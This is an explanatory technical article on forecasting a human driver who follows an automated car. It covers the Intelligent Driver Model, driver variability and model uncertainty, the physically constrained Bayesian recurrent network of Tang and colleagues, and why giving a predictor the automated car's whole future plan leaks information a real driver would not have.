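# Predicting Human Drivers with Bayesian Neural Networks for Autonomous-Vehicle Planning in Car-Following

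## Car-following and the need to predict a range of responses

In car-following, a driver travels behind another vehicle in the same lane and keeps adjusting speed in response to it. Engineers have modelled this behaviour mathematically since the 1950s, mostly to simulate congestion. The models are also useful for automated cars, which often have a person driving behind them. When an automated car brakes, that person may respond quickly, slowly or hardly at all, so the car's planning software needs to predict a range of responses. Abrupt braking by automated vehicles already in service has been a factor in rear-end crashes and recalls.

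The car in front is the leader and the car behind is the follower. In the central case, the leader is automated and a person drives the follower. The bumper-to-bumper gap and the two speeds describe the pair at any moment. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *When Context Is Not Enough*, write the general car-following model as a function that gives the follower's acceleration from the gap, the follower's speed and the difference between the speeds.

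That function is a driver policy, a rule that gives a driver's next action from what the driver has recently observed. A forecast also needs a dynamics model, the equations that turn the two cars' actions into their next gap and speeds. In *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms for Modeling and Predicting Human Driver Behavior*, which covers 200 driver models, Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2020) separate the two and note that engineers can often model the vehicle dynamics accurately. If the leader covers 1.9 m in the next tenth of a second and the follower covers 2.0 m, the gap shrinks by 0.1 m, whatever the drivers are thinking. The policy is harder to model because nobody can observe the thinking behind a decision, and drivers vary widely in skill, preference and style.

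A rollout applies the policy and the dynamics model in turn at each time step. The policy gives an action, and the dynamics model uses it to compute the next gap and speeds, which become the policy's next inputs. The rollout's horizon is how far ahead it reaches. Tang, Chen and Tomizuka (2019) use rollouts in *Adaptive Probabilistic Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Through Physically Feasible Bayesian Recurrent Neural Network*. Their Bayesian recurrent neural network (BRNN) learns the policy from data and takes the dynamics as known.

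### The Intelligent Driver Model

The standard hand-written policy is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used in 2000 to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. It sets the follower's acceleration to

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

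| Symbol | Meaning | Typical value |
|---|---|---|
| $v$ | follower's speed | observed |
| $s$ | gap to the leader | observed |
| $\Delta v$ | follower's speed minus leader's speed | observed |
| $v_0$ | speed the driver would choose on an empty road | 120 km/h |
| $\delta$ | how sharply acceleration fades near that speed | 4 |
| $s^*$ | gap the driver wants at this moment | computed |
| $s_0$ | gap kept at a standstill | 2 m |
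| $T$ | time gap the driver wants to keep | 1.6 s |
| $a$ | maximum acceleration | 0.73 m/s² |
| $b$ | comfortable deceleration | 1.67 m/s² |

The first two terms in the bracket describe an empty road: the driver accelerates at $a$ from rest and eases off as the speed nears $v_0$. The last term slows the car and grows with the square of the ratio of the wanted gap to the actual one. For a follower at 20 m/s, 25 m behind a leader at the same speed, the wanted gap is 2 + 20 × 1.6 = 34 m. The car is too close, so the formula gives a gentle deceleration of about 0.7 m/s².

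When the follower closes in quickly, the term with $\Delta v$ dominates. Treiber and colleagues show that if a steady deceleration $b_k$ would just avoid hitting a stationary obstacle, the IDM brakes at roughly $b_k^2/b$. A car that needs to brake at 3.3 m/s² therefore starts at about 6.5 m/s², roughly twice what the situation demands. This extra braking brings the situation under control early and keeps the model free of collisions.

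The IDM never produces a rear-end collision. This is an advantage for simulating jams but a serious limitation for forecasting the driver behind an automated car, because a planner that relied on the IDM would never foresee such a collision. The formula contains no reaction time and always returns the same acceleration for a given situation. *Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models* extends the IDM and similar models with finite reaction times and estimation errors. However, a single fixed reaction time would still describe only one driver on one occasion.

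### A braking example

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 25 m apart, when the leader starts to brake. The follower continues at 20 m/s for a reaction time $t$ and then brakes at 6 m/s² until it stops. These numbers are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

If the leader also brakes at 6 m/s², each car needs 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 m of braking distance. The follower travels a further $20t$ metres before it begins. The cars stay apart as long as

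$$20t + 33.3 \le 25 + 33.3,$$

which gives $t \le 1.25$ s. The braking distances cancel, and the driver has exactly the time it takes to cover the original gap. *Effect of Five Driver's Behavior Characteristics on Car-Following Safety* uses the same comparison of stopping distances as its condition for avoiding a rear-end collision.

If the leader brakes at 3 m/s², it takes 66.7 m to stop. Comparing stopping distances would now give a limit of 2.92 s, which is slightly too high because the follower brakes later but harder, so the cars can touch while both are still moving. The speed at which the gap closes rises by 3 m/s every second until the follower brakes at time $t$, when it reaches $3t$. It then falls at the same rate, since the follower brakes at 6 m/s² and the leader at 3 m/s², and returns to zero at time $2t$. The gap has by then shrunk by the area of a triangle with base $2t$ and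 height $3t$, which is $3t^2$. The cars collide if $3t^2 > 25$, or $t$ exceeds 2.89 s.

Now let reaction times vary across drivers, following a normal distribution with a mean of 1.0 s and a standard deviation of 0.3 s.

| | Leader brakes at 6 m/s² | Leader brakes at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Longest safe reaction time | 1.25 s | 2.89 s |
| Smallest gap for the average driver | 5 m | 22 m |
| Share of drivers who collide | about 20% | fewer than one in a billion |

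A forecast for the average driver shows no collision in either column. But under hard braking, the limit is 0.83 standard deviations above the mean, and a fifth of a normal distribution lies beyond it. A driver who takes 1.6 s hits the leader at about 9 m/s. An automated leader with 67 m of clear road ahead could avoid nearly all of this risk by braking gently, but a planner that considers only the average driver would not choose the gentler stop to protect the follower.

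The normal distribution is a convenient simplification. According to *Tuning Collision Warning Algorithms to Individual Drivers for Design of Active Safety Systems* (2014), virtually every study of drivers' reaction times has found a distribution with a long tail of slow responses, which transport researchers often approximate with a lognormal curve. With a lognormal distribution of the same mean and standard deviation, the share of collisions under hard braking is 18%, almost unchanged, but the share under gentle braking rises from less than one in a billion to roughly one in 12,000. The choice of curve therefore matters most in the tail, which contains the slow responses that lead to rare collisions.

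The assumed reaction times are also long compared with at least one measurement. In *EEG-based emergency braking intention detection during simulated driving*, ten subjects took 0.763 s on average to start braking after the lead car's brake lights came on, with a standard deviation of 0.157 s. If reaction times were normally distributed with those values, only about one driver in a thousand would take longer than 1.25 s, though the slowest response in the experiment was 1.49 s. People in a braking experiment may well be more alert than drivers in ordinary traffic, whose average reaction time could be considerably longer.

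Drivers also adapt their braking when they react late. In *The effect of an occlusion-induced delay on braking behavior in critical situations*, a simulator study, drivers whose view was blocked for two seconds braked late but harder, and the smallest gap hardly changed. In the example above, the driver who reacts after 1.6 s would still stop in time by braking at 7.6 m/s² instead of 6. Assuming a fixed deceleration therefore probably overstates the number of collisions, although drivers can compensate less when the leader is already braking hard.

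### Driver variability and model uncertainty

The spread of reaction times in the example is a case of driver variability, which means that different drivers, or the same driver at different times, act differently in the same observed situation. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. In *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data*, Kesting and Treiber (2008) fitted simple models, including the IDM, to recorded driving. The fitted models had errors of 11% to 30%, and Kesting and Treiber attributed much of the error to differences between drivers and to drivers changing their own style during the recordings.

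Repeated runs make it possible to separate differences between drivers from variation within each driver. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models*, analysed 11 people who each followed an automated leader up to 12 times while it ran the same speed programme. Stable differences between drivers made up 75.3% of the residual variance, and changes from run to run within a driver made up 24.7%. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, studied 63 people in a driving simulator and found that differences between drivers accounted for 52% to 77% of the variance in the main outcomes. The percentages describe different quantities, so their similarity means little. But both studies suggest that a car could narrow its forecast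 considerably by learning something about the particular person behind it, though some spread would remain.

Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from having too little data or the wrong data, and more data could reduce it. A policy fitted to dry motorways may be badly wrong about a follower on packed snow, and a policy fitted to data with no follower 4 m behind at 100 km/h has little basis for predicting how one would respond. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) describes epistemic uncertainty as a measure of familiarity, meaning how close a new context is to those the system has encountered before.

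The braking example shows how the two interact. Suppose an engineer estimates the mean reaction time by measuring each of ten drivers once. If the standard deviation between drivers is 0.3 s, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.1 s. Under hard braking, one driver in eight collides if the true mean is 0.9 s, and three in ten do if it is 1.1 s. Measuring a thousand drivers would almost settle which figure is right, but it would not change how quickly any driver reacts.

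A planner should therefore respond differently to driver variability and model uncertainty. It needs margin for driver variability, such as gentler braking, an earlier start or more room in front, because more data will not remove the slow responses. High model uncertainty means that the forecast itself may be unreliable, so the planner should fall back on cautious behaviour for the moment and developers should collect recordings of that kind of situation. A system that combines both into one wide forecast loses this distinction, and may drive too cautiously for years in situations that a few weeks of data would have resolved.

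The boundary between them moves because what counts as "the same observed situation" depends on what the sensors observe. A driver's slow response looks random if the model receives only gaps and speeds, but much less random if it also receives a camera image of the driver looking at a phone. Zhang and colleagues note that persistent patterns in a model's errors may indicate a missing variable.

### Neural networks, mixtures and Gaussian processes

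A policy that covers a range of responses has to return a distribution over actions. Three families of model recur in this field.

An ordinary neural network turns inputs (here the recent gaps and speeds) into an output (the follower's next action) through layers of weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear function between layers. Training gives each weight a single value, whereas a Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights. To make a forecast, a program draws one complete set of weights, computes the action, and repeats this many times. The predicted actions agree where the training data constrain the weights tightly and tend to spread out in unfamiliar situations. This spread represents model uncertainty. Driver variability needs a separate source of randomness, because drivers would still vary even if their population were perfectly known. The BNN that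 Tang and colleagues adapted for their policy has a random input alongside the observed ones, as well as random noise on the output. The random input passes through the nonlinear layers, so the resulting distribution can have a complicated shape, including several peaks.

A Gaussian mixture model (GMM) builds a distribution as a weighted sum of bell curves:

$$p(x) = \sum_{k} w_k\,\mathcal{N}(x;\,\mu_k,\sigma_k^2), \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

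Each curve has its own centre $\mu_k$, width $\sigma_k$ and weight $w_k$. Suppose that one second after the leader brakes, 80% of followers are braking at around 6 m/s² and 20% have not yet reacted. A mixture of two curves can represent both groups, whereas a single bell curve would centre on 4.8 m/s², a rate at which almost nobody is braking. Researchers often use the separate curves to represent modes of behaviour such as accelerating, cruising and braking.

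A Gaussian process (GP) is a distribution over functions. For any finite set of inputs, the function's values at those inputs jointly follow a Gaussian distribution, and a kernel specifies how strongly any two of them vary together. A common choice is

$$k(x,x') = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance and the length scale $\ell$ sets how far apart two inputs can be before knowledge of one says little about the other. Fitted to recorded driving, a GP gives a mean acceleration and a variance for every combination of gap and speeds, with a small variance near recorded situations and a larger one far from them. At any one input its forecast is a single bell curve, so a plain GP cannot represent the split between drivers who have reacted and drivers who have not.

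### Scoring a forecast

Each stretch of driving happens only once, so the record contains a single trajectory to compare with the forecast distribution. The usual score is the log likelihood, which is the logarithm of the forecast's probability density at the observed outcome, and higher scores are better. For example, suppose two forecasts of a reaction time are both centred on 1.0 s, with standard deviations of 0.3 s and 0.1 s. If the driver reacts after exactly 1.0 s, the wide forecast scores 0.29 and the narrow one 1.38. If the driver takes 1.25 s, the scores are −0.06 and −1.74. In each case the central estimates of the two forecasts have the same error, so comparing average errors would not distinguish them.

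Zhou and colleagues examine a popular but harmful way to score a random model, which is to simulate many runs and average each run's squared error against the recording. The expected score is the sum of the squared error of the mean path, the variance of the real driving, and the variance of the simulated runs. An engineer can adjust only the simulator's mean and variance, and the easiest way to improve the score is to shrink the simulated variance to zero, which makes the model deterministic. Scores such as the log likelihood avoid this problem because they are strictly proper, meaning that, averaged over many outcomes, the true distribution scores better than any other.

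A forecast is well calibrated, in the statistical sense, if events it gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time and its 90% bands contain about 90% of outcomes. (Traffic engineers also use "calibration" to mean fitting a model's parameters.) This standard is hard to meet. When Zhou and colleagues fitted a randomised IDM to about ten drivers following the automated leader and tested it on runs left out of the fit, the best of four fitting methods produced 90% bands that covered only 42.1% of the held-out data. A planner that trusted those bands would encounter behaviour it considered unlikely more than half the time. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful, however. A forecast that gives every driver the distribution of the whole population can be perfectly calibrated and still much wider than necessary for the driver actually following.

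### Passing uncertainty from one component to the next

A distribution over the follower's actions helps only if the rest of the vehicle's software can use it. McAllister and colleagues describe that software as a pipeline in which perception turns sensor data into a description of the scene, prediction estimates how other road users will move, and a decision component converts the predictions into steering and braking. They argue that testing each component in isolation cannot establish safety, because errors that are tolerable in one component add up across the pipeline. They cite the first fatality involving an assisted driving system, in which the perception software failed to distinguish the white side of a trailer from bright sky and the error carried through to motion planning.

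They propose that every component take into account the uncertainty of its input and pass on the uncertainty of its output, so that the system commits to a single choice only at the end, when the car must steer or brake. Their example is an automated car approaching an intersection where an oncoming car is about to turn across its path. The perception software detects the oncoming car but misses its indicator and its position in the turning lane. If the software outputs only its best guess, the prediction component has no basis for predicting a turn. Adding the probability that the indicator is on lets the prediction component compute the chance that the oncoming car will block the way, and the decision component can then slow the automated car.

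The braking example has the same structure. Under hard braking, the follower's longest safe reaction time is the gap divided by the speed. If the sensors report 25 m when the true gap is 21 m, the true limit is 1.05 s and 43% of drivers would collide, about double the 20% that the planner would compute. The planner therefore needs the gap measurement's margin of error as well as a good model of the driver.

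The argument is persuasive, but it rests on a hypothetical intersection, and the 2017 paper reports no trial in which such a pipeline prevented crashes. McAllister and colleagues acknowledge that they knew of no work on prediction that took uncertain inputs from perception, and that they expected the computation to be extremely difficult in real time. They also leave open whether effort should go into estimating uncertainty better or simply into building a better model, which seems a fair question for any Bayesian method in this field.

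One of their criticisms applies directly to car-following. A pipeline that first predicts and then decides treats the surrounding traffic as if it moved independently of the automated car's choices. But drivers respond to those choices, and the paper lists rear-end collision avoidance among the situations that call for reasoning about both together. Ignoring the car's plan also makes the forecast too vague, because over 3 to 10 seconds the distribution of other vehicles' possible positions could cover the entire road. A lead car choosing between braking at 6 m/s² and 3 m/s² needs a separate forecast of the follower for each.

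## A learned driver policy inside a known vehicle model

The BRNN takes the automated leader's planned actions as input, so a planner can compare forecasts of the follower's behavior when the leader brakes hard and when it brakes gently. Tang and colleagues break each forecast into identical 0.2 s steps, taking the follower's action from the learned policy and the leader's from the plan.

### State, actions and update equations

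The state consists of the gap $d$, the follower's speed $v_p$ and the leader's speed $v_q$. (In the paper, P is the human follower and Q the automated leader. One figure caption swaps the letters, but the text and equations use them this way.) Each car's action also consists of numbers that anyone could read off a recording, namely the distance $\Delta d$ that the car covers during the step and the change $\Delta v$ in its speed. The update equations are

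$$d_{i+1} = d_i - \Delta d_{p,i} + \Delta d_{q,i} + \omega_{1,i}$$

$$v_{p,i+1} = v_{p,i} + \Delta v_{p,i} + \omega_{2,i}$$

$$v_{q,i+1} = v_{q,i} + \Delta v_{q,i} + \omega_{3,i}$$

where the $\omega$ terms are Gaussian noise that allows for errors in the dynamics model. The rest is bookkeeping.

The policy is a neural network that receives the ten most recent states, which span 1.8 s, and returns $\Delta d_p$ and $\Delta v_p$. Its output is a distribution, so the next state has a distribution too:

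$$p_\theta(x_{i+1}\mid x_{i-m:i},a_{q,i}) = \int p(x_{i+1}\mid x_i,a_{p,i},a_{q,i})\;p_\theta(a_{p,i}\mid x_{i-m:i})\;da_{p,i}$$

Here $x$ is the state, $a_p$ and $a_q$ are the two cars' actions, $\theta$ denotes the policy's parameters, and $m = 9$ is the number of earlier states the policy receives in addition to the current one. The integral runs over the follower's possible actions. It multiplies each action's probability density under the policy by the density of $x_{i+1}$ under the dynamics given that action, and sums the products. If the policy gave the follower a 70% chance of covering 4.0 m and a 30% chance of covering 3.9 m, the next gap would have a 70% chance of one value and a 30% chance of a value 0.1 m larger.

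A large collection of rollouts approximates the distribution of future trajectories, so this integral does not have to be solved for the whole horizon. In the car-following tests, each rollout had 30 steps and covered 6 s.

In the earlier hard-braking example, both cars travel at 20 m/s, 25 m apart, and the leader plans to brake at 6 m/s². In 0.2 s, the leader loses 1.2 m/s and covers 3.88 m. The follower's numbers below are invented, and the $\omega$ terms are zero for simplicity.

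| | Start | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's planned action | | 3.88 m, −1.20 m/s | 3.64 m, −1.20 m/s |
| Network's output for the follower | | 4.00 m, 0.00 m/s | 4.00 m, 0.00 m/s |
| Noise added to that output | | +0.01 m, −0.02 m/s | −0.01 m, +0.01 m/s |
| Gap after the step | 25.00 m | 24.87 m | 24.52 m |
| Follower's speed after the step | 20.00 m/s | 19.98 m/s | 19.99 m/s |
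| Leader's speed after the step | 20.00 m/s | 18.80 m/s | 17.60 m/s |

At the first step, the policy's input contains only steady driving. At the second, the latest of the ten states in the input shows the leader travelling 1.18 m/s slower than the follower. A policy fitted to people should still return almost no braking, because drivers need time to respond. *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023), which presents a forecasting model from the self-driving company Waymo, cites a finding that unimpaired drivers generally take at least 500 ms to release the accelerator after a vehicle ahead brakes. The response should therefore appear in this rollout from about the fourth step. From the eleventh step on, every state in the policy's input is a prediction, so early errors influence later actions.

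### One sampled driver for each rollout

The policy has the form

$$a_{p,i} = g(x_{i-m:i},\,z;\,\mathcal{W}) + \epsilon_i$$

where $g$ is the neural network, $\mathcal{W}$ its weights, $z$ the random input and $\epsilon_i$ Gaussian noise. At the start of a rollout, the program draws one set of weights and one value of $z$ and keeps them for all 30 steps. It draws $\epsilon$ afresh at every step.

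A draw of $\mathcal{W}$ and $z$ gives a complete rule for responding to any sequence of gaps and speeds. A follower might brake late and hard under one rule, and early and gently under another. Because the rule stays the same throughout the rollout, a follower who responds weakly in the first second also responds weakly in the fifth. Each rollout in effect samples one driver, who also has small moment-to-moment irregularities. Tang and colleagues acknowledge the assumption that the policy stays fixed over the horizon, and their method for fitting the model to an individual driver also relies on it.

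Keeping the draw fixed makes the forecast much wider. Suppose the follower's speed change in each 0.2 s step has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, equivalent to an acceleration of 0.5 m/s². If each follower keeps the same deviation for 6 s, the standard deviation is 3 m/s for final speed and 9 m for position. If the deviation is redrawn at every step, the deviations mostly cancel, and the standard deviations are only about 0.55 m/s and 1.9 m. With fresh noise alone, a planner's forecasts would almost never include a follower who brakes too weakly for several seconds, the kind most likely to hit the leader. Real drivers probably lie between these extremes, since a lapse of attention lasts longer than 0.2 s but rarely for a whole journey.

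However, the model's mathematics only partly supports interpreting the draw as "a driver." Tang and colleagues adapted a network in which each training example had its own $z$, which could account for differences between examples. They gave all examples the same $z$ because it would otherwise be unclear which value to use for a new one. The shared $z$ acts like another weight, so the posterior over $\mathcal{W}$ and $z$, taken literally, describes uncertainty about a single policy that all drivers share. With more recordings, that uncertainty should shrink until only $\epsilon$ represents the differences between drivers.

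In practice, the training method can keep the posterior wide enough to cover different drivers, so the forecasts may still be good. But the posterior's width no longer indicates how much of the spread comes from driver variability and how much from model uncertainty, a distinction a planner needs.

### How physically feasible are the forecasts?

The paper's title calls the network "physically feasible", and the abstract says the embedded physical model ensures feasibility. The claim is partly justified. A model that predicts future positions directly, as some mixture models do, can place the follower 30 m ahead at one moment and 28 m ahead at the next. In the BRNN, apart from the small $\omega$ terms, the gap changes only by the distances the cars cover, and the speeds change only by the stated speed changes.

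The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the network outputs displacement and speed change separately. A car that slows steadily from 20.00 to 19.98 m/s over 0.2 s covers 3.998 m, but in the first step of the table, the follower covers 4.01 m. This 12 mm discrepancy is harmless, and random discrepancies of this size would largely cancel over a rollout, but systematic ones would accumulate. If the network returned 5 cm too much displacement at every step, the gap would close by an extra 1.5 m over 6 s without either car's speed accounting for it. Training on real trajectories should discourage such errors, but the equations do not rule them out.

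The published equations also do not bound the acceleration. Gaussian noise has no upper or lower limit, so any speed change is possible, however unlikely. A change of −3 m/s in one step, for example, is a deceleration of 15 m/s², but tyres on a dry road can produce only about 8 to 10 m/s². A follower that has already stopped can also draw another negative speed change and start moving backwards.

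The gap can also fall below zero. This is an advantage in one respect, because it lets the BRNN forecast the rear-end collisions that the IDM rules out. But the equations would let the follower drive through the leader, so the planner has to count a collision as soon as the gap reaches zero and ignore the rest of that rollout.

A stricter vehicle model would begin with a single action. Oh and Peng (2019), in *Impact of Traffic Lights on Trajectory Forecasting of Human-driven Vehicles*, also joined a learned human policy to known dynamics, but their policy returns only an acceleration $a$. Speed and position both follow from it:

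$$v_{n+1} = v_n + a_n\,\Delta t, \qquad d_{n+1} = d_n + \tfrac{1}{2}(v_{n+1}+v_n)\,\Delta t$$

where $d$ is now the car's position along the road. With these equations, displacement and speed cannot disagree. Two separate outputs do have a practical attraction, in that recorded positions and speeds seldom agree exactly and a network with two outputs can fit both.

Oh and Peng trained a policy to forecast the motion of cars near a signalised intersection in Ann Arbor, Michigan, using about 500,000 short sequences from 50 cars. One version of the policy returns a Gaussian mixture over accelerations. Near a light that has just turned yellow, the car stops in some of its rollouts and drives through in others, whereas a single most likely forecast would show only one of these outcomes. Forecasts from the deterministic version improved when they removed the car in front from its inputs, with mean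 position error during green phases falling from 1.18 m to 0.78 m. Oh and Peng attribute this to errors in the front car's future, which they had to predict with another policy. An automated car that forecasts the driver behind it largely avoids this problem, because it is the front car and already has its own plan.

Limits on acceleration would be the next addition. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026), a planner for urban driving, restricts acceleration and steering rate to fixed ranges before passing them through a kinematic bicycle model, which represents a car by one steered front wheel and one rear wheel, so the car can turn but cannot slide sideways. It applies these limits to the automated car's own plan, but a designer could also limit a human follower's acceleration by passing the policy's noisy output through a function that levels off at, say, −9 and +3 m/s². The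 dynamics could also hold a stopped car at zero speed. Steering matters little while both cars stay in one lane.

Even a perfect vehicle model would not make the simulated driving realistic. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) applies much the same arrangement as the BRNN to roundabouts, merges and intersections. A learned policy returns an acceleration and a steering angle, and a kinematics model executes them. When the policy was trained by plain imitation of recorded actions, 10.6% of vehicles had collided and 5.9% had left the road after 10 s of simulation. When it was trained with a method that rewards human-like behaviour over longer stretches of simulated driving, the figures were 0.65% and 0.23%. The collisions under plain imitation all involved physically possible movements, so the vehicle equations could not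 prevent them.

### What the follower can react to

In the integral above, the leader's action $a_{q,i}$ appears in the dynamics but not in the policy. Tang and colleagues reason that people decide based on what they have observed and cannot directly observe another driver's decision. When the leader brakes, the gap and the leader's speed change immediately, and the policy receives the new values one step later. This extra delay of 0.2 s is well below the half-second that drivers need to release the accelerator. Seff and colleagues use that half-second to justify the same simplification in their model, where road users choose their next movements independently within each step.

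The policy likewise has no access to the leader's later actions. For example, two plans for the leader might be identical for the first second, after which one continues at a constant speed and the other brakes. If both forecasts use the same random draws, the leader's speed first differs between them at 1.2 s, the policy can respond during the next step, and the follower's motion first differs at 1.4 s.

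Many forecasting models work differently because giving a network the whole plan at once is easy and improves its test scores.

### Giving the model the whole plan

The idea came partly from the same research group at Berkeley. In *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka (2018) argued that people anticipate what other vehicles will do. For example, a driver who thinks a neighbouring car will merge may slow down before it moves over. They therefore wanted a forecast to depend on the automated car's future plan as well as on the past, and aimed to reproduce how the driver would think "if he had known" that plan.

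*Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, 2021) developed this into a large neural network, intended to let a planner predict what another agent will do if the automated car takes a given action. The training data covered 19 million driving scenarios. In 95% of the training samples, the network received the complete recorded future of one vehicle and learned to predict the futures of the others over 15 s. At test time, a planner would replace the recorded future with the automated car's plan.

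Across more than 8 million pairs of vehicles, the additional input reduced the average position error, weighted by the probability of each predicted trajectory, from 3.49 m to 3.14 m, or about 10%. On Argoverse, a public benchmark, it reduced a related error measure by 0.8%. Tolstaya and colleagues gave three reasons to avoid step-by-step rollouts: small errors compound over the steps, the variety of the samples is hard to control, and relying on random samples is risky in a safety-critical system. These objections also apply to the BRNN.

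They also describe a failure in which two cars in parallel lanes slow down for a traffic light and the network treats the braking of one as information about the other. In their words, the model cannot "differentiate between correlation and causation". Their score for how strongly two vehicles interact shares this limitation because it is mutual information, which has the same value in both directions. It therefore cannot show that influence in car-following runs mostly from the leader to the follower.

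### Observing a plan and carrying it out

In *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) argue that a planner should not use such a model to judge its own plans, because observing that a car followed a trajectory is different from making it follow that trajectory. Two of them had written the 2018 paper with Sun, and Chen Tang had led the work on the BRNN.

In recorded traffic, drivers adjust to one another. If a recording shows a car accelerating through a junction without hesitation, another driver had probably given way, because otherwise the first driver would have slowed. The car's trajectory is therefore evidence about the other driver. An automated car that decides in advance to accelerate has no such evidence, and the other driver doesn't know its plan. In causal inference notation, $p(y \mid x)$ is the distribution of $y$ after observing $x$, and $p(y \mid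 do(x))$ is its distribution after someone sets $x$ regardless of what would normally have determined it. A planner needs $p(y \mid do(x))$, which the 2022 paper calls interventional prediction.

The demonstration simulates two cars heading for the same collision point, each 15 m from it. The human-driven car travels at 8 m/s and the robot car at 5 m/s. Both follow a version of the IDM with random accelerations, and a car yields if it would reach the point later than the other at their current speeds. The robot car then departs from this behaviour and accelerates at 5 m/s² until it reaches 10 m/s.

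The cars risk colliding because the robot car reaches the collision point after 1.75 s and the human-driven car, at a constant 8 m/s, would arrive after 1.88 s. At the start, the human driver is 1.9 s away and the robot car 3.0 s away, so the human driver has priority. If the human driver keeps a constant speed, priority passes to the robot car only after 0.75 s, when the human driver is 9 m from the collision point. Until then, the human driver has no reason to slow under the rule.

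Tang and colleagues used 10,000 simulated trials to compare two forecasts of how a human driver responds to a robot car's aggressive plan. The conditional forecast used normal interactions, weighted by how well the robot car's movement matched the plan. In that forecast, the human driver always yielded and the cars never collided. In the other, the robot car carried out the plan, and the human driver sometimes did not yield and otherwise began to slow much later. A planner using the conditional forecast would have classified an unsafe manoeuvre as safe.

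The example deliberately uses a random acceleration with a standard deviation of 4 m/s² at every step, which makes the cars far more erratic than real ones. It shows that the error can be serious, but gives little indication of how serious it is in ordinary traffic.

For an automated leader, the corresponding error would be predicting that the follower starts braking too early. In the hard-braking example, about 20% of drivers collide when reaction times average 1.0 s. If the model predicted that every follower would react 0.4 s sooner, the predicted collision rate would fall to about 1.5%, and the planner might accept a dangerous stop.

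### A test on real recordings

Nobody can replay a real junction with a different plan, so Tang and colleagues looked for a symptom in recordings. What a car does between 2 s and 6 s from now cannot affect how another driver behaves during the next 2 s. If including that part of the plan improves the forecast of those first 2 s, the model must be using information the driver did not have.

They tested Trajectron++, a leading forecasting network, on nuScenes, a public collection of urban driving. They split the automated car's 6-second future into three equal segments and measured how much each contributed to the forecast of other vehicles over the first 2 seconds. They replaced a segment with samples of what the car might plausibly have done and recorded how much the forecast error grew. They repeated this for every combination of real and replaced segments and averaged the results. This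 average is called a Shapley value and comes from a method for dividing credit among the members of a team.

| Reduction in average position error over the first 2 s | Original network | With the faulty connection blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for 0–2 s | 1.48 cm | 0.53 cm |
| Plan for 2–4 s | 0.49 cm | 0.00 cm |
| Plan for 4–6 s | 0.44 cm | 0.00 cm |

In the original network, 39% of the improvement came from parts of the plan that lay in the future. A single connection caused this by letting a summary of the complete plan influence the hidden random variable that Trajectron++ draws to shape the whole forecast. The BRNN has no equivalent connection because it draws $z$ and its weights without using the plan.

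Blocking the connection reduced the network's improvement in log likelihood over a version that received no plan from 0.25 to 0.09, but barely changed its position error. A contest judged by likelihood would therefore favour the faulty, unblocked network. Tang and colleagues propose that benchmarks exclude any model whose later segments contribute more than a small threshold.

The leak was real but small, averaging less than 1 cm of position error. The values varied widely between recordings, and the largest effects probably come from the few scenes in which road users interact strongly. Tang and colleagues concede that the safety consequences are hard to measure without trying such a model on the road, so their argument for danger depends mainly on the simulated junction.

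A year later, Seff and colleagues at Waymo, including Benjamin Sapp, who had worked on the 2021 model with Tolstaya, reached a similar conclusion. They ran the same network on Waymo's public dataset in three ways: with no information about the other vehicle's future, with that future revealed one step at a time, and with all of it revealed at once. The main accuracy score rose by 3.7% with stepwise information and by 8.2% with the full future, so more than half of the 8.2% gain came from information that a real driver would not have. Seff and colleagues write that the better scores came largely from predictions that would make no sense as reactions.

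Their example is an automated car stopped behind another vehicle. In recordings, a car in that position moves forward when the vehicle ahead does. A model that receives the automated car's whole plan may therefore predict that the vehicle ahead will leave if the plan is to move forward. The plan then looks safe, but carrying it out causes a rear-end collision.

### Stepwise forecasts in recent planners

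Several later systems also reveal the plan one step at a time, as the BRNN does. *Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models* (2023) formalizes this principle as causal consistency, under which nothing the automated car does after a given stage may affect predictions up to that stage. Encoding the whole planned trajectory at once violates this condition. Konstantinidis and colleagues note that stepwise forecasts also let the automated car revise its plan during the rollout as the other drivers respond.

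The same fault has reappeared in traffic simulators that take written instructions. In *CaFe*, Tung, Phoolari and colleagues (2026) give the example of a car privately instructed to cut in late. In some simulators, the car behind slows before the manoeuvre begins because the instruction has influenced its behaviour too. Their test runs each scene twice with the same random draws. In the second run, the instructed car repeats its movements exactly, but the simulator no longer has the instruction, so any change in the other vehicles must come from the instruction itself. The instruction displaced between 23% and 83% of nearby uninstructed vehicles in existing designs, and none in CaFe, which keeps each instruction separate.

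This test is cleaner than the Shapley values because it needs no assumptions about plausible alternative futures. The BRNN would pass the equivalent test by construction, since its policy receives only past states. Tung and colleagues accept that revealing a vehicle's future can be legitimate when forecasting recorded traffic, but they object to doing so when simulating a driver who is supposed to react. They also allow for the anticipation that Sun and colleagues had in mind, if it comes from visible cues such as a car slowing or lining up for a turn.

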